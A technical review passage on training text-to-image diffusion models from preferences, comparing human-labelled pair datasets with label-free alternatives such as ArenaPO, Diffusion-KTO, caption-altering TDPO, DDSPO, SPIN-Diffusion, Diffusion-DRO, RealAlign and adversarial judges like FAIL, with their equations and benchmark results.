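The number of pairs is a poor measure of human work. A person who ranks four images produces six pairs, so the 645,090 training pairs in HPDv2 came from 107,515 rankings, each by one person. Pairs from one ranking cannot contradict each other, and a mistake about one image affects three of the six. Collecting 100,000 pairs takes between 0.9 and 1.9 million judgements at HPDv3's rate of 9 to 19 per pair, but took fewer than 17,000 rankings in HPDv2.

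Repeated judgements are useful because people often disagree. In Xu and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed on 65% of pairs, and two members of the research team agreed on 71%. Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and colleagues to guess which image a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen. The guesses scored 68%, with half credit for some ties, compared with 57% for random guessing. The guessers didn't know what the user had in mind, so their score partly reflects how much of the user's intention was missing from the prompt.

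Disagreement also depends on which images people compare. In HPDv2, annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. In on-policy training, both images come from the same model and are likely to be close in quality. Fresh pairs may therefore need several judgements each, which raises their cost further. HPDv3's confidence filter makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes the close cases.

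### Reward models use the same labels

Training with a reward model doesn't avoid these costs, because the reward model is itself trained on human labels. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward on ImageRewardDB, HPSv2 on HPDv2, and HPSv3 on HPDv3. Once trained, though, a reward model can score any number of new images without further labelling. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight GPUs, and it scored 70.5% on the guessing task, slightly higher than the human guessers.

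A developer can also have a model label the pairs. VisionPrefer contains about 1.2 million comparisons labelled this way, but *EditReward* (2025), in a survey of datasets, lists the labelling model's bias as VisionPrefer's weakness.

Most papers measure success with PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward, which were all trained on human preference labels, so even a method that trains without such labels usually depends on them for its test results. If a method is trained on Pick-a-Pic and tested with PickScore, both its training and its test scores reflect the preferences of the same volunteers.

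### What a pair leaves out

A label records which image a person preferred but not by how much. A clean portrait preferred to one with three arms gets the same label as a portrait preferred to a near copy. Many judgements of the same pair would reveal the difference, since an overwhelming majority suggests a large gap, but Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2's training set contain only one person's choice per pair.

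The label also doesn't show whether either image is good. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) show winning images from Pick-a-Pic v2 that have local artefacts and unnatural colours, and won only because the other image was worse. They argue that when both images are flawed, it is hard for a model to learn from the label how to improve. Reward models trained on such pairs have the same problem.

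Labels also go out of date. The pairs contain the faults of the generators that made them, and a newer model may have different ones. Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, warn that changing the base model may require collecting new preference data. The drop in SDXL's scores after training on Pick-a-Pic's winners alone is consistent with this warning. HPDv3 includes images from stronger generators, such as FLUX.1 Dev, but also from some much older than SDXL. Li and colleagues found that training on its winners lowered SDXL's scores too.

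### Estimating the size of a preference

ArenaPO (Li et al.) estimates how much better the winning image is, without requiring more human labels. It uses information about which generator made each image, which datasets record but Diffusion-DPO ignores. If a strong generator's image beats a weak one's, the gap between the images is probably large, but if the weak generator's image wins, it is probably only slightly better.

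The program first treats the dataset as a tournament. Each generator has an estimated ability μ and a spread σ. After every comparison the winner's μ rises and the loser's falls, by more when the result was unexpected, much as in chess ratings. Once the ratings settle, the quality of each image counts as a random draw from a bell curve with its generator's μ and σ. The difference in quality between two images then also follows a bell curve, with mean m = μʷ − μˡ and spread s = √(σʷ² + σˡ²). Since the winner did win, the difference must be positive, and its average given that fact is

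G = m + s · φ(m/s) / Φ(m/s)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. When both spreads are 1, s is 1.41.

| Winner's average ability minus loser's | Expected gap G |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.58 |

The loss is the one from Diffusion-DPO with an extra margin:

L = −E[ log σ( −βT·ωₜ · ( Δʷ − Δˡ + γ·G ) ) ]

The constant γ, set to 0.001, puts the gap on the same scale as the denoising errors. Suppose βT = 200, the weight is 1, and the policy has already reached a difference Δʷ − Δˡ of −0.005. With no margin, the pair's gradient is proportional to σ(−1) = 0.27. This factor rises to 0.30 with G = 0.83 and to 0.34 with G = 1.58, so pairs with a large expected gap keep influencing training for longer.

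Li and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested with prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. The table gives average ImageReward scores.

| Training | SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic v2 | SD 1.5, HPDv3 | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic v2 | SDXL, HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Winners only | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| ArenaPO | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

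ArenaPO has the highest score in every column, but its lead is large only over Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training Diffusion-DPO on HPDv3 instead of Pick-a-Pic closed most of that gap.

A further test casts doubt on how much the estimated gaps contribute. When the team gave every pair the same margin of 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.65 on Pick-a-Pic, compared with 0.69 for ArenaPO and 0.17 with no margin. The team calls the gains from a uniform margin limited, but on this measure they equal over 90% of ArenaPO's improvement over no margin. The estimated gaps mattered more on K-Sort Eval, an automatic benchmark designed to separate methods more clearly. The original model scored 20.03, the best uniform margin 21.16 and ArenaPO 21.63.

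Some of the ratings are odd. In HPDv3, VQ-Diffusion, a small early model, ranks above real photographs and Midjourney, while SDXL ranks below Stable Diffusion 1.1. These rankings may partly reflect which generators the dataset happened to pair. Such errors carry over into training. A win for Stable Diffusion 1.4 over VQ-Diffusion counts as a surprise and gets an expected gap of only 0.32, whereas a win for FLUX.1 Dev over HunyuanDiT gets a gap of 4.80.

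ArenaPO still needs human-labelled pairs, and the two images in each pair must come from different generators. If both come from the current policy, m is always zero and every pair gets the same margin. The method can therefore extract more from old public datasets, but it adds no pair-specific information for new samples from the current policy.

### Good and bad labels without pairs

Many websites already collect likes and dislikes for single images, which are cheaper to gather than paired labels. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* introduces Diffusion-KTO, a method designed to learn from them. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

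As in Diffusion-DPO, the implicit reward of an image at one noise level is v = −β·Δ, where Δ is the policy's denoising error minus the reference model's, and β absorbs the constants. Training maximises

E[ σ( s · ( v − z ) ) ]

with s = 1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one. The reference point z is the average implicit reward over a batch of unrelated examples, or zero if that average is negative. A good image raises the objective if its reward is above z, and a bad one if its reward is below.

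Using σ rather than the log σ of Diffusion-DPO changes how much each example influences training. The slope of σ is 0.25 at zero but only 0.018 at 4 and −4, so examples that the policy already handles well have little effect, as do those whose labels strongly contradict it. With log σ, the slope at −4 would be 0.98, so a mislabelled image could have a large influence. In a two-dimensional test, training with a curve like the one in Diffusion-DPO pushed samples so far from the bad points that they also left the region of good ones. A curve that emphasised gains behaved much like ordinary training on good examples, and the S-shaped σ gave the best balance.

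The researchers did not have a dataset of likes, so they converted the paired comparisons in Pick-a-Pic v2 into labels for individual images. They counted an image as good if anyone had preferred it to another, and as bad otherwise. This gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. During training, they sampled good images 80% of the time, although these made up only about a quarter of the total.

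Human judges preferred Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-KTO to the original model in 75% of comparisons, to a version trained only on the preferred images in 72%, and to a version trained with Diffusion-DPO in 69%. The study collected 300 responses. If they were spread evenly, each comparison had about 100, and each figure could be off by roughly nine points. Diffusion-KTO also did better on automatic scores, but by varying margins. It scored higher than Diffusion-DPO 78% of the time on ImageReward and only 52% on HPSv2.

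This is good evidence that an algorithm doesn't need to know which winner was paired with which loser. It is weaker evidence that likes from a website would work as well, because the good and bad images here came from the same prompts and were judged by people comparing two images side by side.

When two images are compared as a pair, anything they share because of their prompt cancels out. This doesn't happen when images are labelled separately, and z can't correct for individual prompts because it is one average for a whole batch. Suppose people like almost every picture of a kitten and dislike most pictures of crowded streets. The good set will fill with kittens and the bad set with streets. Training then rewards the policy for generating better pictures of kittens and worse pictures of streets, even though nobody wanted the street pictures to get worse. Chen and colleagues make a related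 argument for using closely matched images, which let a model improve quality without unrelated differences affecting what it learns. Developers could balance the two sets by subject, but they would have to know which differences matter.

### Comparing captions instead of images

Xian and his co-authors obtain matched comparisons without human judges by keeping the image fixed and changing the text. They start with an accurate caption and have a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, alter one element of it. "Three trees" might become "five trees", or "inside" might become "outside". The edits cover objects and their number, attributes such as material or style, position and movement, and setting, but they instruct the model not to change colours. They treat the original caption as the winner and the altered one as the loser, and call the method text preference optimisation.

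The derivation starts from a reward for captions given an image, so the DPO formula contains the probability of a caption, p(c | x), which an image generator doesn't provide. Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x)

The probability of the caption on its own, p(c), is the same under the policy and the reference model. The probability of the image on its own, p(x), is not, but both captions belong to the same image, so it cancels. The loss for TDPO, the version based on Diffusion-DPO, is therefore

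L = −E[ log σ( −β·ωₜ · ( Δ(x, cʷ) − Δ(x, cˡ) ) ) ]

where Δ is again the change in denoising error. The policy has to become better at denoising the picture when it has the right caption than when it has the wrong one. A second version, TKTO, treats matching and altered captions as separate good and bad examples.

TDPO also shares the main weakness of Diffusion-DPO, which is that the loss can fall because the error on the loser grows. Image quality deteriorated after several hundred training steps. The team fixed this by capping the error on the altered caption at a set distance above the reference model's, so that increasing it further doesn't lower the loss.

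In the main experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two stages. They first used ordinary training on a large set of captioned images from DALL·E 3, a stronger generator, then applied each preference method to 100,000 of those images. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO need losing images, so the team generated these from the altered captions. The table shows how often the resulting model's images scored higher than the original Stable Diffusion 1.5's on each automatic measure, using HPSv2 prompts.

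| Second stage | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 52% | 76% | 76% |
| Diffusion-DPO, generated losers | 77% | 55% | 59% | 70% |
| TDPO | 83% | 56% | 79% | 82% |
| Diffusion-KTO, generated losers | 80% | 54% | 76% | 77% |
| TKTO | 80% | 56% | 81% | 81% |

Most of the advantage over the original model came from imitating DALL·E 3, before any captions were altered. The text comparisons then added three to seven points on each score. Generating the losing images with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium raised Diffusion-DPO to 77% on HPSv2 and 75% on ImageReward, still below TDPO.

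Xian and colleagues also trained on the captions and winning images from Pick-a-Pic, and compared the result with published figures for methods trained on the full pairs. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, TDPO beat the original model 76% of the time on ImageReward, compared with 64% for Diffusion-DPO. Ordinary training on the winning images also reached 76%, and on HPSv2 it had a higher win rate than TDPO, 84% to 76%. They say their method used no human annotation in this experiment, but people had chosen the winning images. Human labels influenced the main experiment more indirectly, because the team picked the saved version of each model that scored best on automatic measures, most of which were trained on human choices.

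Altered captions can represent preferences about whether an image matches its prompt, which is a substantial part of what people want. Xian and colleagues point to several pairs in a public set of human comparisons where annotators chose the more faithful of two attractive images, such as the one that showed two portals instead of one. They also found that models that separated right from wrong captions more clearly tended to get higher scores from reward models.

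But the picture is the same under both captions, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is beautiful or well drawn. If the person in it has three arms, training still makes the model more likely to produce that picture for the correct caption. The method therefore depends on good training images. Results also vary with which caption edits are used. Leaving out changes to objects lowered TDPO's win rate on CLIP from 57% to 56%. Leaving out changes of position raised TKTO's win rate on HPSv2 from 71% to 73%, perhaps because words such as "left" are ambiguous when the viewpoint is unclear.

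### Comparing a prompt with a degraded copy

Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) present DDSPO, a method that needs neither human labels nor a supply of good images, in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*. DDSPO gets both good and bad behaviour from the reference model. The model usually matches the full prompt better when given that prompt than when given a degraded version, so DDSPO treats its behaviour under the full prompt as the preferred one.

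In the main version, the program takes 200,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and deletes between 40% and 70% of the tokens in each at random. The reference model generates an image from the full prompt c and another from the degraded prompt c⁻. The program then adds noise to both. Diffusion-DPO would train on the noise just added, but DDSPO trains on the reference model's own predictions:

L = −E[ log σ( −β · ( Dʷ − Dˡ ) ) ]

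Dʷ = ‖ε_ref(xₜʷ, c) − ε_θ(xₜʷ, c)‖²

Dˡ = ‖ε_ref(xₜˡ, c⁻) − ε_θ(xₜˡ, c)‖² − ‖ε_ref(xₜˡ, c⁻) − ε_ref(xₜˡ, c)‖²

Dʷ keeps the policy close to the reference model's prediction for the full prompt, while Dˡ grows as the policy moves away from the prediction for the degraded prompt. Suppose each prediction were a single number, the same for both images: 1.0 with the full prompt and 0.6 with the degraded one. If the policy moves from 1.0 to 1.1, Dʷ is 0.01 and Dˡ is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so the loss falls. If it moves to 0.9 instead, Dʷ is still 0.01 but Dˡ is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, so the loss rises.

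Training pushes the policy's prediction past the one for the full prompt, away from the one for the degraded prompt. Classifier-free guidance does much the same during sampling, using an empty prompt instead of a degraded one. Some of DDSPO's gain may therefore resemble the effect of stronger guidance built into the weights. A fair test would compare the DDSPO-trained model with the original model at several guidance strengths.

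The reference model supplies a target at every noise level, so the comparison doesn't have to depend on a judgement of two finished images. To measure how much this helps, Kim and his co-authors trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three methods on the same automatically made pairs.

| Training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Distance from real photographs (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.315 | 13.1 |
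| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 0.372 | 18.0 |
| DSPO | 0.484 | 0.379 | 18.3 |
| DDSPO | 0.505 | 0.382 | 16.4 |

T2I-CompBench, like GenEval, tests whether an image combines objects and attributes as specified in the prompt. Diffusion-DPO achieved about three-quarters of DDSPO's gain on GenEval and 85% of its gain on T2I-CompBench, so most of the benefit came from the degraded prompts and a smaller part from the step-by-step targets. All three methods moved the images further from real photographs, though DDSPO moved them the least.

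The same procedure raised GenEval from 0.52 to 0.60 on SDXL, and from 0.68 to 0.73 on SANA, a newer flow-matching model. On SDXL, IterComp reached 0.61 and CaPO 0.59 using human-labelled data or reward models, so free comparisons did about as well as expensive ones for this kind of preference.

Making the losing images takes time, so the team also tried replacing them with unrelated images from the good set while keeping the degraded prompts. GenEval fell from 0.505 to 0.489, and T2I-CompBench rose slightly, from 0.382 to 0.384. Using a matched image made little difference here because the contrast was in the prompts.

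Unlike altered captions, degraded prompts can also be used to teach a model about appearance. Kim and colleagues had another language model, LLaMA 3, rewrite each prompt so that it would give an uglier picture. The scores below are averages from reward models.

| Training | Human labels | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2 | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.95 | 21.14 | 27.89 | 22.27 |
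| Diffusion-DPO | Pick-a-Pic | 27.25 | 21.34 | 28.55 | 22.61 |
| Diffusion-KTO | Pick-a-Pic | 27.89 | 21.39 | – | – |
| SPO | Pick-a-Pic | 27.50 | 21.41 | 29.21 | 23.11 |
| DDSPO | None | 27.46 | 21.35 | 28.78 | 22.70 |

DDSPO used no human labels and matched or slightly beat Diffusion-DPO. It did worse than Diffusion-KTO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and clearly worse than SPO on SDXL. SPO compares candidates at each denoising step using a reward model trained on human choices, so human judgement seems to provide information about appearance that rewritten prompts don't.

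In DDSPO, the developer chooses which preference to teach by choosing how to damage the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, random deletion gave the best GenEval score, 0.505, compared with 0.476 for prompts rewritten to be ugly. On HPSv2, the ugly prompts scored higher, at 27.51 compared with 27.28 for deletion. A person comparing images can object to a fault that nobody anticipated.

The method also works only for qualities that the reference model already varies in response to the prompt. If the model draws deformed hands as often from a full prompt as from a degraded one, the difference between its two predictions gives no information about hand quality. Adding "deformed hands" to the losing prompt would help only if the model had learned to connect those words with the fault. Altered captions have a similar limitation because the hands are identical on both sides of the comparison, whereas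 a person comparing two finished pictures would easily see the fault.

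## Can examples of good images replace both reward models and pairs?

Altered captions and degraded prompts carry little information about how a picture should look, whereas a good picture shows this. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* that many collections contain only one picture per prompt. Each such picture can serve as a demonstration, which is an image treated as a good example without a matched worse one.

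The simplest way to use examples of good images is supervised fine-tuning, which continues ordinary denoising training on them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning on only the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic did about as well as the best improved versions of Diffusion-DPO.

But the generator makes no images during this training, so its own mistakes never enter the loss. If it often draws hands with six fingers, training on pictures of normal hands makes that less likely only indirectly, and nothing measures how often the sixth finger still appears. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this to behavioural cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. A small error takes the learner into a situation the expert never faced, where it makes a larger one. Similarly, an error in one step of a diffusion model produces a slightly wrong, partly noisy image, and every later step has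 to continue from it.

### Using an earlier version of the model as the loser

SPIN-Diffusion, by Yuan and her co-authors, adds the missing signal by using images from an earlier version of the model. At the start of each round, the program freezes a copy of the generator, which makes an image for each demonstration's prompt. The demonstration counts as the winner and the copy's image as the loser. The copy is also the reference model. With a logistic loss, one of several that the theory allows, the objective has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's. The trained model then becomes the frozen copy for the next round.

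Yuan and her co-authors prove that the model has nothing more to learn once its images have the same distribution as the demonstrations. Winners and losers then come from the same distribution, so their effects on the gradient cancel on average. Supervised fine-tuning has the same ideal endpoint, so the methods differ in practice by how close they get to it with limited data. In the paper's experiments, supervised fine-tuning stopped improving after about 50,000 examples.

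They used the winners from Pick-a-Pic as demonstrations and discarded the losers. The table shows average scores on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. They generated five images per prompt and kept the one with the best average score, so all the scores are higher than they would be with one image per prompt.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.20 | 0.82 | 5.77 |
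| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.45 | 1.11 | 5.95 |
| Diffusion-DPO, trained by the same team | 21.89 | 1.05 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 1.01 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 1.11 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 1.12 | 6.25 |

SPIN-Diffusion matched Diffusion-DPO without using the losing images. Its clearest lead was on the aesthetic score, but that score agreed with people's choices only 52% of the time on a sample of 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 62% for ImageReward and 74% for PickScore. Three rounds of self-play barely raised the ImageReward score above that of supervised fine-tuning.

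### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, replace the separate rounds with one continuous training run. Their method, Diffusion-DRO (denoising ranking optimisation), comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The inverse problem starts with good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Here the reward must satisfy

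E_demonstrations[ r(x) ] ≥ E_policy[ r(x) ]

so that demonstrations score at least as high as the policy's own images on average. The classical approach alternates between two kinds of training. One finds a reward that widens the gap between demonstrations and policy samples, and the other trains the policy to close it. Because the two work against each other, training is often unstable.

Diffusion-DRO makes the policy half unnecessary by writing the reward of a denoising path as a log-ratio:

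R_φ(path) = β · log( p_φ(path) / p_ref(path) ) + β · log Z

The symbol φ stands for the weights of a second copy of the generator. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

p\*(path) = p_ref(path) · exp( R_φ(path)/β ) / Z = p_φ(path)

The exponential undoes the logarithm, and then p_ref and Z both cancel, so the best policy for this reward is the generator inside the reward. Once φ improves, the program can update the policy just by copying φ's weights. DPO uses the same algebra, but it ranks winners above losers, whereas Diffusion-DRO ranks demonstrations above the policy's own samples.

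The path probabilities again reduce to denoising errors. Leaving out the weights on different steps, the loss is

L(φ) = E[ max( m, Δ_demo − Δ_own ) ]

Δ_demo = ‖ε − ε_φ(x̄ₜ, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x̄ₜ, c)‖²

Δ_own = ‖ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε_φ(xₜ, c)‖² − ‖ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε_ref(xₜ, c)‖²

Here x̄ₜ is a demonstration with noise ε added, and xₜ is a partly noisy image that the policy, with weights θ, reached while sampling. For xₜ, the target is the policy's own noise prediction. Unlike Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-DRO therefore uses states from a real denoising path for the policy's half of the comparison. It also does not apply log σ to the margin, so it can train on one random step at a time without the inequality that Diffusion-DPO needs.

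Lowering Δ_demo is supervised fine-tuning. Raising Δ_own moves φ away from what the policy currently predicts on its own samples. The threshold m, set to −0.001, stops training on an example once its margin is wide enough, which keeps Δ_own from growing without limit.

The program copies φ into the policy every M updates. Wu and colleagues explain that copying too rarely lets φ overfit to an outdated policy, while copying too often leaves φ few updates in which to learn the difference between the policy's images and the demonstrations. They set M to 1.

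This setting has a surprising consequence. If the program copies the weights after every update, θ and φ are identical when the next update begins, so ‖ε_θ − ε_φ‖² is zero. A squared distance has zero gradient at zero, so the term that should push the model away from its own samples has no direct effect. In the algorithm as published, what remains is supervised fine-tuning with a filter. The program trains on a demonstration only while

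Δ_demo + ‖ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε_ref(xₜ, c)‖² > −0.001

Suppose the second term is 0.0005 and the reference model's error on the demonstration is 0.1000. If the policy's error is 0.0995, the sum is zero and training continues. If the policy's error is 0.0980, the sum is −0.0015 and the program skips the example. Making the two copies differ in any way, such as by using averaged weights for one of them, would restore some of the push.

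The filter could still matter a lot. The main experiment used 500 demonstrations and made 1,600 updates with batches of 256, so each image came up about 800 times. Skipping images the model has already learned would reduce overfitting.

### What 500 demonstrations achieved

To find demonstrations, Wu and colleagues scored the roughly one million images in Pick-a-Pic v2 with HPSv2 and kept the top 500. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these and compared it with publicly released models. For a fairer comparison, they also trained Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO from a model already fine-tuned on the same 500 images. The table shows how often Diffusion-DRO's image scored higher on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

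| Diffusion-DRO compared with | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88% | 89% | 48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the 500 images | 71% | 58% | 66% |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 56% | 71% | 58% |
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 78% | 84% | 41% |
| Diffusion-DPO after fine-tuning on the 500 | 64% | 56% | 59% |
| Diffusion-KTO, released model | 74% | 67% | 42% |
| Diffusion-KTO after fine-tuning on the 500 | 70% | 59% | 64% |

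Most of the improvement came from imitating the 500 selected images. Supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates them, raised the average PickScore from 20.68 to 21.24, and Diffusion-DRO raised it to 21.52. On ImageReward, supervised fine-tuning achieved 87% of Diffusion-DRO's gain. The released Diffusion-DPO model had a lower PickScore than either, 21.00, despite being trained on the full set of hundreds of thousands of pairs.

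In a user study, 35 people judged the images for each of 60 prompts per comparison, and the majority decided the winner. Diffusion-DRO won on 45 prompts against the original model, 40 against the fine-tuned Diffusion-KTO and 34 against the fine-tuned Diffusion-DPO. The last result could easily be due to chance. The study did not compare Diffusion-DRO with supervised fine-tuning alone, which would have directly tested whether people notice what the new loss adds.

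### Photographs as winners

Chen and colleagues criticised preference pairs in which both images are flawed, so their method, RealAlign, uses professional photographs as the good examples. It starts with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and keeps the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. A network called U²-Net finds the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints that region to fit the caption. This leaves the background unchanged but usually makes the main subject worse.

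The program discards pairs whose two versions have almost equal PickScores. It then ranks the remaining 4,041 pairs by the photograph's PickScore and keeps the top 512. No one labels anything, and the whole process takes about 52 hours on one graphics processor.

Training first uses the Diffusion-DRO loss, with the photographs as demonstrations, to make the generator's images more like them. It then applies Diffusion-DPO to the 512 pairs, with the model from the first stage as the reference. The table compares the result with Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic. DeQA measures image quality. The two base models were tested on different prompts.

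| Base model | Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | RealAlign | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Diffusion-DPO | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
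| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | RealAlign | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

RealAlign did at least as well as Diffusion-DPO on all four measures. Its largest lead is on HPSv3, but this is weak evidence because HPSv3 was trained on the dataset that supplied the photographs. The DeQA scores for the newer model are more informative. Training on Pick-a-Pic, whose images come from older generators, lowered that model's image quality, while training on the photographs raised it.

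On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised PickScore more than the second stage alone did (to 20.87 versus 20.74), but the second raised DeQA more (to 3.93 versus 3.75).

Careful repainting turned out to be unnecessary. When the team replaced the repainted photographs with new images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the captions, PickScore was 21.05 and DeQA was 4.00. RealDPO applies a similar idea to video, using real footage as the winners.

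### A judge that learns during training

Another way to use demonstrations is to train a network to tell them apart from the generator's images, and use its output as the reward. This network is a discriminator, and the approach is adversarial because the generator learns to fool it while it learns to keep up. The discriminator assigns each image a score s(x) and minimises

−E_demonstrations[ log σ(s(x)) ] − E_policy[ log(1 − σ(s(x))) ]

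With enough data and capacity, the best possible score is

s(x) = log( p_demo(x) / p_θ(x) )

This score is positive for images that are more common among the demonstrations than in the generator's output, and negative for images that are less common. If a three-armed figure appears in one in a thousand demonstrations and equally often in the generator's output, its score is zero. If the generator began producing it half the time, the score would fall to ln(0.001/0.5), or about −6.2, whereas a frozen reward model that overrated the figure would continue to do so. But once the generator matches the demonstrations, every score is zero, so an ideal discriminator gives no reward for surpassing them.

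*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3. Its good examples are eight images per prompt from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. One version of the method, Adv-GRPO, uses PickScore as the starting judge. Whenever the generator's images score higher on average than these examples, which the researchers treat as a sign of reward hacking, the method retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two groups apart.

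This version reached an original PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, and human evaluators preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons. It did not fully remove the bias, because Mao and colleagues report that training with PickScore still tended to lower image quality relative to the original model.

Another version uses no human preference labels in the judge. It takes features from DINO, a vision network trained without labels, and trains only a small scoring layer on top. Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of its images to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. They also preferred its images to those from supervised fine-tuning more than 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality, which is the best human evidence here that learning from the model's own samples helps beyond imitation alone. Its PickScore rose only from 21.70 to 21.90,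 so that metric would have been a poor guide to how much people liked the change.

FAIL, from Ma and colleagues, tests more directly whether the judge needs to keep training. They trained FLUX.1 Dev on 13,000 prompts, each with one image from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and compared several ways to continue after supervised fine-tuning. FAIL-PD follows the discriminator's gradient back through one denoising step. FAIL-PG treats the discriminator's output as an ordinary reward and compares images within a group, as GRPO does. Another method uses a frozen judge, which has the same architecture as the discriminator and was trained on the same demonstrations, but its training stopped before the generator's began. Online DPO has no judge and always treats the demonstration as the winner and a fresh image from the policy as the loser.

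| Training | Steps | UniGenBench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| Frozen judge, following its gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Frozen judge, following its gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Online DPO | 400 | 62.83 | 10.73 |
| FAIL-PD | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| FAIL-PD | 800 | 63.38 | 11.17 |
| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

Training with the frozen judge improved the model briefly and then made it worse, even though the judge's reward kept rising. This did not happen with the moving judge. But online DPO did about as well as FAIL-PD after the same number of steps, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from comparing demonstrations with fresh samples, whether or not a network scores them. Ma and colleagues object that online DPO penalises the policy's images even when they are good, whereas a discriminator can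 reward them. FAIL-PG's higher scores are consistent with that argument.

FAIL also brought the generator closer to the demonstrations than supervised fine-tuning did. By one measure, the distance between the generated images and the demonstrations was 18.3 for the original model, 9.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.8 for FAIL-PD after 800 steps.

Adversarial training is fragile, however. FAIL-PG collapsed after about 450 steps unless the program excluded samples that had moved unusually far from the reference model. Without supervised fine-tuning first, FAIL-PG and online DPO could collapse within about 100 steps. FAIL-PD did not collapse, but it scored only 55.23 on UniGenBench after 800 steps. These comparisons also rely on automatic judges rather than people.

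Adversarial methods replace the fixed reward model with one that keeps training on the generator's current outputs. This model needs no preference labels because it learns to tell demonstration images from generated ones, and the source of each image is already known. It can still be wrong, and Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a reward model and a policy that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

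A discriminator may also reward differences unrelated to quality. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, the same procedure made the generator produce images in those styles. This is useful for customising a model, but it shows that the score measures resemblance to the references.

A conventional reward model can add some of what a model doesn't learn from imitating good images. Ma and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPSv3's gradient alone and got an HPSv3 score of 12.21 and a UniGenBench score of 58.50. Adding FAIL-PD raised these scores to 12.94 and 60.88. FAIL-PD alone followed prompts better, with a UniGenBench score of 62.17, but its HPSv3 score was lower, at 10.82. FAIL-PD's discriminator seems to have limited the damage from reward hacking without removing it.

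### Who decided that the examples were good?

All of these methods depend on a judgement made before training starts.

| Method | Demonstrations | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN-Diffusion | Pick-a-Pic winners | Volunteers compared pairs |
| Diffusion-DRO | 500 Pick-a-Pic images | HPSv2 ranked them |
| RealAlign | 512 photographs | Photography sites selected them, then PickScore ranked them |
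| Adv-GRPO | Images from Qwen-Image | The researchers picked a strong generator |
| FAIL | 13,000 images from Gemini 3 Pro | The researchers picked a strong generator and filtered its output |

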